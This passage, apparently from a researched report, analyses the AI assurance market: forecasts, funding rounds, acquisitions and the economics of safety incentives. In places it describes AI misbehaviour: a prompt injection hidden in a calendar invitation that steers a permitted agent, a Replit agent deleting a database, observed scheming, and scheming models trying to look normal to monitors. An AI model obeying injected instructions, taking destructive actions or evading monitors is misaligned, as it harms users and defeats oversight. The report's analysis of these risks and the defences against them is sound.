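Analysts disagree about the size of the cybersecurity market, although it is much older than the AI assurance market and many of its largest suppliers publish their accounts. Forrester's *Global Cybersecurity Spending To Exceed $300B By 2029* gives $174.8 billion for 2025. McKinsey estimates about $200 billion for 2024, a year for which Forrester's growth rate implies about $155 billion. The investor Geoff Ralston puts the market at $300 billion, which Forrester does not expect it to pass until 2029. Ralston's figure is less than twice Forrester's for 2025,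 but forecasts for AI assurance in 2030 differ by a factor of 37, far more than ordinary disagreement about which products to include would produce.

Juniper's forecast is also ambitious compared with the cybersecurity figures. McKinsey expects cybersecurity to grow 12.4% a year up to 2027. If that rate continued until 2030, McKinsey's $200 billion would become about $400 billion. At the 11% a year that Morningstar expects, Forrester's figure would reach about $295 billion. Assurance at $276 billion would then be between 68% and 94% of the size of cybersecurity, up from less than 2% seven years earlier.

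If AI soon does much of the world's work, checking it could cost as much as protecting computers does now. Companies may need controls that cybersecurity never supplied, because an agent that makes payments can cause a loss without any attacker. But much of what they will buy is cybersecurity. Aembit's short-lived credentials for agents, for example, extend a business that Forrester already counts under identity and access management. Adding the whole assurance market to the whole cybersecurity market would count such products twice.

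McKinsey's survey of more than 200 cybersecurity leaders suggests a lower number. About 52% said that securing AI would raise what they pay suppliers by more than 5%. If those companies account for 52% of the $200 billion and spend exactly 5% more, while the others spend nothing extra, the increase is $5.2 billion a year, close to Gartner's forecast for 2027. The true figure could well be higher, since "more than 5%" has no upper limit, but it could also be lower, since respondents reported what they expected to spend and budgets often turn out smaller.

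McKinsey estimated the "addressable market" for securing AI at $10 billion to $15 billion. This is what suppliers could earn if they met all the demand they might reasonably serve, and it was about a hundred times actual spending at the time. McKinsey estimated the addressable market for cybersecurity as a whole at $2 trillion, ten times actual spending. Companies have had decades to buy cybersecurity products, so a large addressable market can remain mostly unsold for a long time.

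### Assurance as a share of AI spending

A forecast of $276 billion might still be reasonable if spending on AI became large enough. Gartner expects the world to spend $2.6 trillion on AI in 2026 and $3.5 trillion in 2027. Spending on securing AI is only about 0.11% of the 2026 total, but more than half of that total pays for infrastructure such as servers, and a company doesn't need a guardrail for every server. Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend $64.3 billion in 2026 on a narrower category, AI models and the platforms for building with them. Spending on securing AI equals 4.4% of that amount.

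The table shows what share assurance would need in 2030 to reach Juniper's forecast or the extended Gartner figure. Gartner's AI spending forecast ends in 2027, so the first row assumes spending keeps growing at 2027's rate of 35%. The infrastructure row adds up regional forecasts from S&P Global (2026). The last row extends Forrester's AI software forecast by one year from $194.3 billion in 2029.

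| Spending in 2030 | Total | Share needed for $276 billion | Share needed for $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI (Gartner) | $8.5 trillion | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| AI infrastructure (S&P Global) | $1.16 trillion | 24% | 1.7% |
| Companies' AI systems (Dell'Oro) | $400 billion | 69% | 5% |
| AI software (Forrester) | $235 billion | 117% | 8.5% |

At the 3.2% in the first row, a manufacturer that spent $1 million a year on AI would spend $32,000 on making sure it worked safely, which many managers would approve. But 3.2% is about thirty times the share that now goes to securing AI, and it assumes that total AI spending will more than double between 2027 and 2030. If AI spending stopped growing in 2027, assurance would need 7.9% of it to reach the same amount.

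The lower rows are closer to the choices most buyers make. A manufacturer, for example, does not build data centres, so its assurance budget will depend on the AI systems it uses. On Dell'Oro's figures, companies would have to spend 69 cents on assurance for each dollar they spend on AI systems. On Forrester's, they would spend more on assurance than on the software it checks. Forrester's forecast may be too low. Gartner expects $453 billion of spending on AI software in 2026, about four times what Forrester's growth rate implies for that year, though the two firms probably define the category differently.

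Frontier labs and cloud companies could make up some of the difference, because they spend heavily and have their own reasons to protect models and chips. A lab that spent $50 billion on computing and 2% of that on securing it would spend $1 billion on security, as much as 5,000 companies paying Noma's listed price of $200,000. But most of that money might go to the lab's own staff or chip suppliers rather than to startups.

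### Who publishes the estimates

Juniper raises money from people who want to invest in AI assurance, so it benefits directly if they believe the market will be huge. DNV, one of Juniper's investors, also sells assurance. Ralston's fund holds shares in assurance and cybersecurity companies. Their figures may still be right, since people who expect a market to grow are the most likely to invest in it. But investors who make such forecasts should publish their assumptions, so that others can check whether the optimism led to the investment or resulted from it.

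The research firms have a different interest. Gartner sells advice to technology suppliers and to the executives who buy from them. Dell'Oro, MarketsandMarkets and Grand View Research sell the full reports behind their headline forecasts, and Grand View charges $4,950 for a single user's copy. A fast-growing market gives more people a reason to buy a report. All four firms still forecast far less than Juniper, which makes their figures somewhat more credible. McKinsey advises cybersecurity companies and, in its article, urges them to sell products for securing AI.

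The UK government wants Britain to lead the industry, and it commissioned both the Frontier Economics and the Perspective Economics studies. Perspective Economics calls its figures indicative. It also explains in detail how it chose the companies, so its £68.6 million figure is easier to check than any of the larger ones, although it covers only 14 firms.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways had no assurance products to sell, but they used the $276 billion figure to support a request for £60 million of public money for research and prizes. They attribute the figure to "new modelling" in the key points on the first page of their briefing, which a minister is most likely to read, and don't name Juniper as the source until the ninth page.

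## What do funding rounds and acquisitions show?

Investors and large security companies are paying a lot for assurance startups, mainly based on what they expect the startups to earn later. In December 2026, F5, which sells network management and security software, agreed to buy the agent security company Zenity for about $700 million. Zenity's annual revenue is probably between $27 million and $40 million. Much of the new money is going to companies that secure agents, and larger vendors are about to make several well-known startups part of their own products.

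### The largest rounds

HiddenLayer plans to spend part of its latest round on software that monitors AI agents as they work, including agents that write code (HiddenLayer, 2026). Neo Security, which raised $100 million, also sells tools for controlling agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Harmonic Security, which raised $50 million, helps companies oversee how their staff use AI, also covers agents, and has more than 100 customers (Lagonsin, 2026). The table compares these rounds with other large ones from 2026.

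| Company | Main category | Amount | Valuation, if reported | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Evaluation | $150 million | $1.7 billion | January 2026 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability | $150 million | $1.25 billion | February 2026 |
| Alice | Evaluation | $140 million | – | 2026 |
| Zenity | Security | $125 million | $500 million | August 2026 |
| Neo Security | Security | $100 million | – | July 2026 |
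| HiddenLayer | Security | $100 million | – | September 2026 |
| WitnessAI | Security | $58 million | – | Early 2026 |
| Harmonic Security | Security | $50 million | – | October 2026 |
| JetStream Security | Governance | $34 million | – | Early 2026 |

Security companies raised nearly half of the $907 million in the table. Arena and Alice together raised just under a third, Goodfire about a sixth and JetStream 4%. The categories are approximate, since Alice also sells guardrails, according to a SecurityWeek headline about its funding round.

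With so few large rounds, the category that raises the most money can change within months, and a count that stopped in May would have given a different impression. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) found that evaluation, interpretability and monitoring received 89% of the money in the first five months of the year. Most of that came from two rounds, Arena's and Goodfire's. Between July and October, Zenity, Neo, HiddenLayer and Harmonic raised $375 million, not far below the $439 million that New Market Pitch had counted for the whole field by May.

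### How concentrated the money is

New Market Pitch counted 54 funding rounds by specialist AI safety companies between January 2024 and May 2026, worth about $1.43 billion. The firm sells market reports and decides which companies count as specialists, so the trend is more useful than the exact totals.

| Period | Rounds | Total raised | Median round | Share of the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
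| 2024 | 20 | $369 million | $18 million | 38% |
| 2025 | 25 | $626 million | $9 million | 48% |
| January to May 2026 | 9 | $439 million | $30 million | 82% |

The jump to 82% exaggerates the change. If all rounds were the same size, the three largest would take a third of the money in a group of nine but only 12% in a group of 25. The 2025 figures are better evidence of concentration. The average round grew from about $18 million to $25 million while the median halved, so a few companies raised much more and the typical company raised less.

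Three of the nine companies in the 2026 count were outside North America, but they received less than 3% of the money. The only European company, Galtea, raised $3.2 million.

Venture capital as a whole has become concentrated, not just funding for AI assurance. Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026) reports that rounds of at least $100 million took 81% of all venture money in the second quarter of 2026. The two-thirds rise in AI safety funding over a year therefore doesn't mean that a given founder can expect to raise that much more.

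### From seed round to Series A

Young companies are raising money in a more difficult market than the large rounds suggest. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures on American deals in the third quarter of 2026 from DataTribe, an investment firm that specialises in young cybersecurity companies. AI security made up over a third of cybersecurity seed deals, and most of those startups were working on agents. But the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell for the second quarter in a row, even though seed deals across all industries reached their highest level in about three years.

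A larger share of a smaller total may not mean many more new companies. If seed deals fell from 100 to 90 while AI security's share rose from 30% to 34%, AI security deals would rise only from 30 to about 31. DataTribe also thinks the decline may be ordinary variation between quarters.

Raising a Series A has become harder. A few years ago, the rule of thumb was that a startup needed about $1 million in annual recurring revenue. DataTribe now puts the figure for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. A startup would need 15 customers to reach $3 million at Noma's listed price of $200,000 a year, or 250 at the $1,000 a month that Goodfire charges for Silico.

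This threshold makes delays in demand more dangerous. The governance startup in the earlier example, which expected 100 customers at $50,000 each, would have had $5 million in recurring revenue if the EU had kept its deadline. Without those customers, it could miss the threshold and run out of money before the law takes effect. A company that tests frontier models may have little recurring revenue because it mostly sells projects.

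Companies that do reach a Series A get better terms. Across all industries, the median Series A valuation before the new money was nearly 4.6 times the median at the seed stage, up from less than three times at the end of 2024. The median Series A round rose from $13.7 million in 2025 to $17.4 million in the first three quarters of 2026.

### Why a valuation does not measure sales

Suppose an investor thinks a startup has a 10% chance of selling for $5 billion in five years and will otherwise be worth nothing. The expected sale price is $500 million. An investor who wants a return of 25% a year would divide this by 1.25⁵, or about 3.05, and value the startup at $164 million today. If a competitor then sells for a high price and the investor raises the estimated chance to 20%, the valuation doubles to $328 million, even if the startup has gained no new customers.

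The terms of a round can also push the valuation above what the whole company would sell for. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a fifth of a startup, which implies a valuation of $500 million. Venture investors commonly have the right to take their money back first if the company sells for a low price. If it sells for $200 million, this investor receives $100 million instead of $40 million. Other shareholders lack this protection, so their shares are worth less than the valuation implies.

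A startup's valuation can rise sharply even when its sales are low. Later in 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than four times its February valuation, although Silico was making little money. The Information reports that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. A lab investigating such breaches could value Goodfire's researchers far more than its subscriptions.

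Startups sometimes achieve the growth that investors expect. Arena's valuation in January was about 57 times the $30 million in annualised revenue it had reported for December. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million by June, and later in the year its valuation rose to $3.1 billion, or 31 times the June figure. Revenue had grown faster than the valuation, so investors were relying less on future growth than in January, although the valuation still assumes a great deal of it.

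### Actual revenue

Few assurance companies publish their revenue. The table includes Vanta, which sells software for security and compliance in general, as a comparison.

| Company | Yearly revenue | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vanta | Over $300 million | Recurring revenue, April 2026 |
| Arena | $100 million | Annualised usage fees, June 2026 |
| Alice | Nearly $100 million | Recurring revenue, including protection for online platforms |
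| Zenity | $27 million to $40 million | Estimate from F5's forecast |
| HiddenLayer | Tens of millions | Recurring revenue, September 2026 |

The Zenity estimate comes from F5's guidance to its shareholders. Deutscher (2026), in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, reports that F5 expects Zenity to contribute $20 million in the current financial year. F5's year ends in September, and it expects to complete the purchase between January and March, so the $20 million covers six to nine months. If sales are steady, Zenity's annual sales are between $27 million and $40 million, and the $700 million price is about 18 to 26 times that amount.

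HiddenLayer says its recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, during which it signed more than 50 new customers. Its chief executive, Chris Sestito, put current recurring revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026). It must therefore have been below $10 million a year earlier, and perhaps below $2 million. The company is unlikely to repeat that growth rate from a larger base. HiddenLayer has raised about $156 million since 2022, probably more than it has earned from customers over the same period.

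HiddenLayer and Zenity together would account for only about 5% of what Gartner expects buyers to spend on securing AI in 2026, even if HiddenLayer's revenue is close to $100 million. Most of that spending must go to other suppliers, probably including many large vendors that do not report AI security revenue separately.

Vanta's figures are encouraging for companies that sell governance software. Fortune (2026) reports that Vanta's recurring revenue tripled in two years, and links its success to employees signing up for AI tools without their security teams knowing. Its existing customers as a group also spend more each year, even though some leave. Vanta's growth shows that a company can build a large independent business by helping others prove that they follow rules. But its customers also have ordinary security requirements to meet, and it is unclear how much they would pay for AI compliance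 alone.

### Acquisitions

Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera, so three of the largest security vendors now each own an AI security startup. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. The table lists announced or reported prices for other recent deals.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Main product | Price |
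|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Guardrails and red-teaming | $180 million |
| July 2026 | Cyera | Oasis Security | Identity, including agents | $1 billion |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | Monitoring of agents | $400 million |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Red-teaming | $95 million |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Agent security | About $700 million |

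Two days after the Oasis deal, Okta announced that it would buy Permiso, another identity company with products for agents. CrowdStrike did not announce what it was paying for its two startups. Those prices come from the Wall Street Journal, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026).

The price F5 is paying for Zenity is uncertain. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) gives the lower figure and describes additional shares meant to keep employees from leaving, which F5 may not count as part of the price. F5 is also buying the business without its cash. Zenity raised money as recently as August, so F5 may be paying Zenity's shareholders separately for whatever cash remains.

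The total value of acquisitions, like the size of the market, depends on what counts as AI assurance. The five deals in the table come to about $2.4 billion. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026) reports that Proofpoint is paying $6.3 billion for the data security company Varonis, partly to improve its AI security. Including that deal would more than triple the total, although most of what Varonis sells has little to do with protecting AI systems. Purchase prices also don't measure spending on assurance, because the money goes to the acquired companies' previous shareholders.

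### Features or companies?

The acquisitions could mean that large vendors see strong demand for AI assurance. They could also mean that the startups sell features that customers expect to get as part of a larger product and will soon stop buying separately.

F5's finances are good evidence that it expects real demand for agent security. It is borrowing $500 million to pay for Zenity, has cut its forecast of earnings per share for the year by 4.1%, and does not expect its profit margins to start growing again until its 2029 financial year. Mentioning agents in its advertising would have cost much less. Security World Market reported that F5 had already bought CalypsoAI and SurePath AI and launched its own AI security platform. Its willingness to pay about $700 million for Zenity as well suggests that agent security is not easy to add to an existing product.

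But the prices only make sense if the buyers can sell these products to many more customers. If F5 wants a 10% return on $700 million, it needs $70 million in profit a year, which is more than Zenity's revenue. If half of each sale is profit, it needs $140 million in annual sales, or 700 customers at Noma's listed price. Zenity would have needed years to find that many large customers by itself. F5 already has a sales force and customers to offer the product to, so Zenity is worth more to F5 than it would be as an independent company.

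F5 also makes a technical case for combining the products. *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (Otto, 2026) reports an example from F5's product chief, Kunal Anand, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. The agent has permission for each step it then takes, so a product that only inspects traffic may not detect the attack. Zenity can identify what the agent is supposed to do, but it can intervene only as far as each connected platform allows. F5 sits in the path of the traffic and can block the hidden instruction while the agent continues its work. Anand was justifying a purchase, but his argument matches the earlier point that filters work better alongside permissions and logs.

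CrowdStrike's plans fit the second reading better. It will turn Fiddler into Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon platform. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, reports that Dreadnode's technology will go into Falcon Guardian, which will recommend improvements based on the weaknesses it finds. These purchases are small for CrowdStrike, which has also agreed to pay $43.9 billion for the network security company Zscaler, 89 times the reported price of the two startups together. Lennon (2026), in *CrowdStrike to Acquire Zscaler in $43.9 Billion Deal*, puts the combined company's expected recurring revenue at more than $10 billion. A vendor of that size could include AI monitoring at no extra charge to keep a large customer, and a startup that sells only monitoring could not match that price.

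Investors seem to have reached a similar conclusion about guardrails. By New Market Pitch's count, companies that mainly sell guardrails raised $51 million in 2024, $21 million in 2025 and nothing in the first five months of 2026. Red-teaming companies raised four rounds in 2025 but only one in early 2026. Companies such as HiddenLayer still sell guardrails and red-teaming, but now bundle them with other controls.

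Startups' prospects may vary by segment. Gartner expects established vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms. It forecasts $891 million of spending on these two segments in 2027, compared with $1.6 billion on application security and usage control, where startups have more room to compete. It also expects larger security companies to buy more of the startups, so the segments with more room may produce good acquisitions but few lasting independent companies.

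Companies outside the security industry also buy AI assurance startups. Anaconda, which supplies software tools for programmers, bought the AI security company Enkrypt AI in August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026). Developers who can test a model in the same software they use to build with it have less reason to buy a separate testing tool.

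Both readings can be right for security products. Customers want agents that don't leak data or pay thieves, and many would rather get the protection from a supplier they already use. The best test will be whether the acquirers can charge extra for what they bought. When F5 announced its purchase of CalypsoAI, it expected the deal to be "immaterial" to its revenue, so the deal was a bet on future sales. If F5 and CrowdStrike later report substantial revenue from these products, the demand was real even though the startups they bought did not stay independent.

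Third-party assessors are harder to absorb into a larger company than guardrail makers, because a favourable audit is less convincing if the auditor belongs to the company it examines, while a guardrail works equally well whoever owns it. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, it could use Goodfire's monitors on its own models, but other labs would hesitate to give Goodfire's researchers access to theirs. Evaluation and audit companies therefore have a better reason to stay independent than most security startups, although they may never be as large.

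### Investors who specialise in AI safety

An ordinary venture fund chooses companies mainly by how much money they could make. Since most startups fail or sell for modest sums, the fund needs a few very large successes. If a $50 million fund wants to return three times its money and owns 10% of each company when it sells, its companies have to sell for a total of $1.5 billion. Zenity is the kind of success such funds look for. Globes reports that the venture firm Vertex, which invested in Zenity at a $15 million valuation in 2021 and still holds about 15%, stands to make 20 to 30 times its initial investment.

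This arithmetic makes some useful companies hard to fund. A business that tests models for ten labs might earn $5 million a year, pay its staff well and find dangerous faults, but it will probably never sell for hundreds of millions. An ordinary fund would reject it or push it towards a larger market, such as monitoring software for any company that uses agents.

Specialist investors also consider whether a company will make AI safer. Geoff Ralston's Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund gives very young companies mentoring as well as money. Juniper Ventures made the first investments from its second fund in Apollo Research, Alien Labs and Workshop Labs, which develops private AI environments for people and organisations with sensitive data. Lionheart Ventures has a broader remit, the "wise development of transformative technologies".

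Halcyon Futures is a non-profit as well as a venture fund, so it can make grants and help start organisations that will never give investors a return. Metaplanet, founded by Jaan Tallinn, also makes grants to projects that do not fit the venture model. It tends to skip immediate risks that already get plenty of attention, which are often the ones companies will pay to reduce.

The money in a specialist fund may also come from investors who want more than a financial return. DNV joined Juniper's second fund as part of a wider plan to invest in AI assurance, after the two had worked together for six months on AI safety and industrial governance. The investment gives DNV an early view of companies whose methods could be useful in its certification business. HiddenLayer's investors include the venture arms of Microsoft and the defence contractor Booz Allen, which may have similar reasons for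 investing.

Specialist funds have little influence over the largest rounds. DNV's $2.5 million contribution to Juniper is about a seventh of the median American Series A. Delta-v Capital, which led HiddenLayer's round, manages more than $1.6 billion and also invests in other software and infrastructure. Lightspeed, a general venture firm, invested in Arena, Fiddler and Goodfire within five months. Specialists can help a company start when it has few customers or an unproven product, but to grow, it will usually need investors who look first at recurring revenue of, say, $3 million.

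## Is AI safety already a large market, or only a future one?

AI safety is already a market worth billions of dollars a year if the term includes protecting companies' AI systems and making them reliable. The market is much smaller if the term means only preventing the catastrophes that many founders in the field worry about most. Demand will probably grow as AI causes more problems and governments regulate it, but companies have little financial reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on strangers.

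### Companies that pay now

Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, argues that safety makes people willing to use a risky technology. Passengers readily board planes because decades of careful work made flying safe, and cybersecurity lets companies do business online. He expects AI adoption to stall unless somebody reduces the technology's risks. On this view, investors who back safety startups can aim only for returns and will still help AI spread.

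Mawby and Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, think companies are the best way to spread safety, even though they call markets "terrible at pricing safety". An executive who would never read a research paper can approve the purchase of a safety product, and a startup soon learns if nobody will buy what it makes. They compare AI to card payments, where the shop's card reader, the payment processor and the bank can each stop a fraud. A request to an AI model also passes through several companies' software, so a startup can add a check without waiting for AI labs to do it.

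Apart Research's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* lists four kinds of business: safe deployment, interpretability and monitoring, aligning models with what users want, and defence against attacks that use AI. Startups now sell products in all four, although few sell alignment under that name.

The sales figures support the claim that companies pay, but the evidence that safety makes adoption possible is weaker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that credible outside audits would give hesitant companies and government agencies confidence, because they could rely on one shared assessment instead of each examining the model. That seems likely for a hospital or a bank, but Ethisphere's survey of compliance teams suggests that most companies have not waited for assurance before using more AI. Aviation is also an awkward example for Ralston, because airlines did not become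 safe through profit alone; governments made aircraft certification compulsory and investigated crashes publicly.

### Customers who may pay later

Petersson calls the AI safety market "very small" and thinks most of the problems it will solve have not happened yet. People will pay once those problems affect them. Until then, a founder cannot easily tell whether a product is any good, because nobody has the problem it is meant to solve. Petersson thinks venture capital suits this kind of long-term bet.

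Petersson's argument is dated, because its example of a model too weak to be dangerous is GPT-4. Hobbhahn (2026), Apollo Research's chief executive, writes in *The case for AGI safety products* that since late 2024 researchers have observed "baby versions" of previously theoretical failures, such as scheming. Ordinary users have encountered some too, as when an AI agent on the programming site Replit deleted a database. Part of the market Petersson expected in the future therefore already exists, mostly as sales of security for agents.

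Companies harmed by safety failures do not always buy a product to prevent them, however. *Why AI safety should be for profit* (2026) collects cases in which companies acted only after legal or financial trouble. In one, xAI's model Grok produced around three million sexualised images in 11 days, by a campaign group's estimate. After California's attorney general opened an investigation, xAI introduced technical restrictions and limited image generation to paying subscribers. Character.AI announced new safety features after families sued over the deaths of young users. Although these cases are good evidence that legal pressure changes companies' behaviour, they are poor evidence of a market for startups, because neither company is reported to have bought anything. Limiting image generation to subscribers may even have raised xAI's revenue.

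In 2024, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways described demand for assurance technology as rising, but saw three challenges for would-be suppliers: startups did not know what future rules would require, they did not know which products would be most useful, and research was a risky investment where demand for a specific technology was still weak. Their main proposal was a three-year plan for compulsory standards, limited to significant risks. They pointed out that national emissions standards had brought large investments into British climate technology. Compliance spending fell when the EU postponed its own AI rules, which suggests that they are right about the importance of law.

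They also recommend prizes. NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge paid out $2 million and, they write, spurred $20 million of investment. A prize costs the government little if nobody wins, but the government has to define success in advance, which is easy for a lunar lander but hard for a model that never deceives its users. One of their suggested prizes avoids this difficulty by offering £10 million for a way to prove facts about a model, such as that its training data contained no sensitive information, without revealing the model itself.

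### Work with too few buyers

Some safety work may never become a business, however capable AI gets. Hobbhahn, who is building a company on the bet that safety work can be a business, thinks that mathematical theories of how AI agents behave and most work on AI governance should stay in non-profits. Other research could earn a little money but never enough to interest investors. *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, by a founder of Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, reports finding few areas outside cybersecurity and evaluations that combined a large market with important safety problems.

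A shortage of customers also makes it harder to recover from a bad idea. Startups often find that their first product does not sell and switch to a related one. If the only possible customers are a few labs and some non-profits on tight budgets, there may be no related product that anyone would buy.

But a market with few buyers can still be large. If ten labs each spent $500 million a year on outside safety work, suppliers would share $5 billion a year. Arena has grown quickly partly by selling to labs, which use its results to make models that users prefer. The more serious obstacle is that labs will pay much more to improve a model than to protect people who never use it.

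### What "AI safety" includes

Much of the dispute comes from different uses of the term "AI safety". Apart Research compares the more than $67 billion invested in AI development each year with $250 million for AI safety, and takes the gap as a sign of commercial opportunity. A reader objected that the $67 billion must include much work on reliability, security, monitoring and oversight. Apart's side replied that the reader was "completely right".

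If 5% of the $67 billion paid for such work, that would be $3.35 billion, about thirteen times the $250 million that Apart counted as safety. Apart also gives CrowdStrike as an example of a company in the field, although CrowdStrike's sales alone are far above $250 million. The post therefore uses a narrower definition of safety to show that it is neglected than to show that it sells.

Ralston and Petersson are also describing different markets, so both can be right about their size. Ralston's fund has invested in companies that work on biological threats, fact-checking and data centre security, while Petersson was thinking of the researchers and officials who buy specialised evaluations. They would disagree about whether revenue from the large market for protecting companies will ever fund the protection of everyone else.

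### When other people bear the harm

The manufacturer has a reason to buy a safeguard for the invoice agent, because it loses its own money if the agent pays a thief. But if a model helps somebody attack a hospital, most of the victims have no contract with the company that built or used the model. This is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it.

Suppose a safety measure costs $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents 0.001 × $1 billion, or $1 million, of harm a year, so society gains $900,000 a year. But if the firm that has to buy the measure would bear only $10 million of the harm, in lost sales and legal costs, the firm saves an average of only 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000, a year. It would lose $90,000 a year by buying the measure, so it declines even if it understands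 the risk perfectly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have the least incentive to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace. Its example is fake intimate imagery, whose victims suffer the psychological and social harm. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a firm that spends heavily on reducing risk may fall behind one that puts speed first.

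Labs may spend too little on preventing harms even when their customers bear the cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice. Each agency's cost per unit is a + b/N^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b/N^β is the added cost of accidents. N is the effective amount of safety training data, b sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how fast more data reduces that expense. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

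An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes business from its rivals, so the agencies generally invest more than would maximise the whole industry's profit. The lab, however, may invest too little, because it invests before it negotiates its fees. Suppose $6 million of training would save its customers $10 million. If the lab expects to recover only half of that saving in higher fees, it would lose $1 million, so it does not do the training. Together, the lab and its customers would have gained $4 million.

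Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a very strict one could slow adoption or drive the lab out of the market. The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents cost the businesses money. It therefore supports Ralston's argument about faults that annoy customers, but has little bearing on the harms to outsiders in the earlier example.

### Liability, insurance and mandates

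Making the firm legally responsible for the full $1 billion could lead it to buy the measure, but the firm might not bear the full amount. A bankrupt firm can pay only what it owns, and victims may be unable to prove what caused their losses. The firm would still buy the measure if it expected to bear at least $100 million of the harm, because 0.001 × $100 million is the measure's $100,000 cost. The table applies different rules to the same measure.

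| Rule | Harm the firm would bear | Firm's yearly gain from the measure | Does it pay $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $10 million | $10,000 | No |
| Full liability, but the firm owns only $50 million | $50 million | $50,000 | No |
| Full liability, but victims can prove the cause only one time in twenty | $50 million on average | $50,000 | No |
| Full liability, and the firm can pay it all | $1 billion | $1 million | Yes |
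| Compulsory insurance at one price for everyone | Almost none | Almost nothing | No |
| Compulsory insurance with a discount for the measure | Its share of the risk, through the premium | Up to $1 million | Yes |

Compulsory insurance can give a firm with few assets a reason to adopt a safety measure, because the premium depends on the harm the firm could do rather than on what it owns. This works only if the insurer offers a discount for the measure. Insurers would have to inspect the measure to judge its value, since a 0.1 percentage point change in risk is far too small to see in their claims data.

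*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance adds most for catastrophes that harm people other than customers. Market pressure already gives companies a reason to avoid faulty products and small accidents. Trout doubts that suitable catastrophe insurance will appear on its own, and recommends that governments require it. The requirement would be narrow, excluding routine losses, and would encourage the biggest developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. A developer could not meet it by setting up an insurer that covers only that developer, because the risk would stay within the same company.

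Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit if insurance became compulsory, although it did not fund the article. A shared insurer would have more reason than a single lab to pay for safety research that helps every developer, because a lab's competitors can use the results. Trout also mentions that a bad enough accident at one lab could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each lab bears only part of that loss.

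A government can also order the firm to adopt the measure. This does not depend on what the firm owns or what victims can prove, but the government has to know that the measure works. If it required one that cost $2 million a year and prevented $1 million of harm, society would lose $1 million a year. Companies may also buy the cheapest product that satisfies the wording of the rule. A subsidy of just over $90,000 would persuade the firm in the example without an order, but taxpayers would pay for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) prefers making companies liable for the largest risks when they use agents that nobody has verified.

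Liability and insurance stop working when the harm is larger than anyone could pay for. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which implies $10 million for each life saved. At that value, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. No lab or insurer could pay that, so only rules that apply before the disaster would be effective.

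### Starting with security

If few people will pay to prevent catastrophes, a founder could first sell something in greater demand and turn to preventing catastrophes later. A reader of Mawby and Landes's essay on the website of BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, recommends starting with security because companies already fear attacks and pay to prevent them. Selling security would bring in revenue and let the founder learn from the failures of customers' AI agents.

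Hobbhahn's more careful version of this argument depends on knowledge transferring from today's products to later risks. The AI systems that matter most must resemble current ones closely enough for today's methods to work on them, and the problems that ordinary customers pay to solve must overlap with the dangerous ones. For example, access controls that keep out a criminal can also restrain a model that pursues its own goals. Hobbhahn calls the transfer argument "load-bearing" and advises anyone who rejects it to reject safety products too.

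The overlap varies between products. A gateway that stops the invoice agent from opening the payroll database works whatever the agent's motives. A filter for hidden instructions in invoices does nothing about a model that misbehaves without being told to. Monitors are somewhere in between. They can be improved using the mistakes of careless agents, but a scheming model, unlike a careless one, would try to look normal.

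Apollo Research is testing the argument in practice. It promised to continue its work on frontier models alongside its new product team (Apollo Research, 2026). Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that the team's monitor for coding agents, Watcher, is "monitoring trillions of agent tokens a month" (tokens are the words and word fragments that models process). A job advertisement, *Apollo Research is hiring*, presents Watcher as a security product that also looks for deception and agents that undermine oversight. This is close to the recommended route, although neither page shows how often Watcher finds deception or whether customers pay for that part of the product.

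Apollo has also red-teamed the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to approve or block their coding agents' actions. OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix the weaknesses found in September. The skills needed to build a monitor for ordinary companies are evidently useful to labs too. But that same month, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. If they are, experience with this year's agents may not be useful for long.

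### Drift towards what sells

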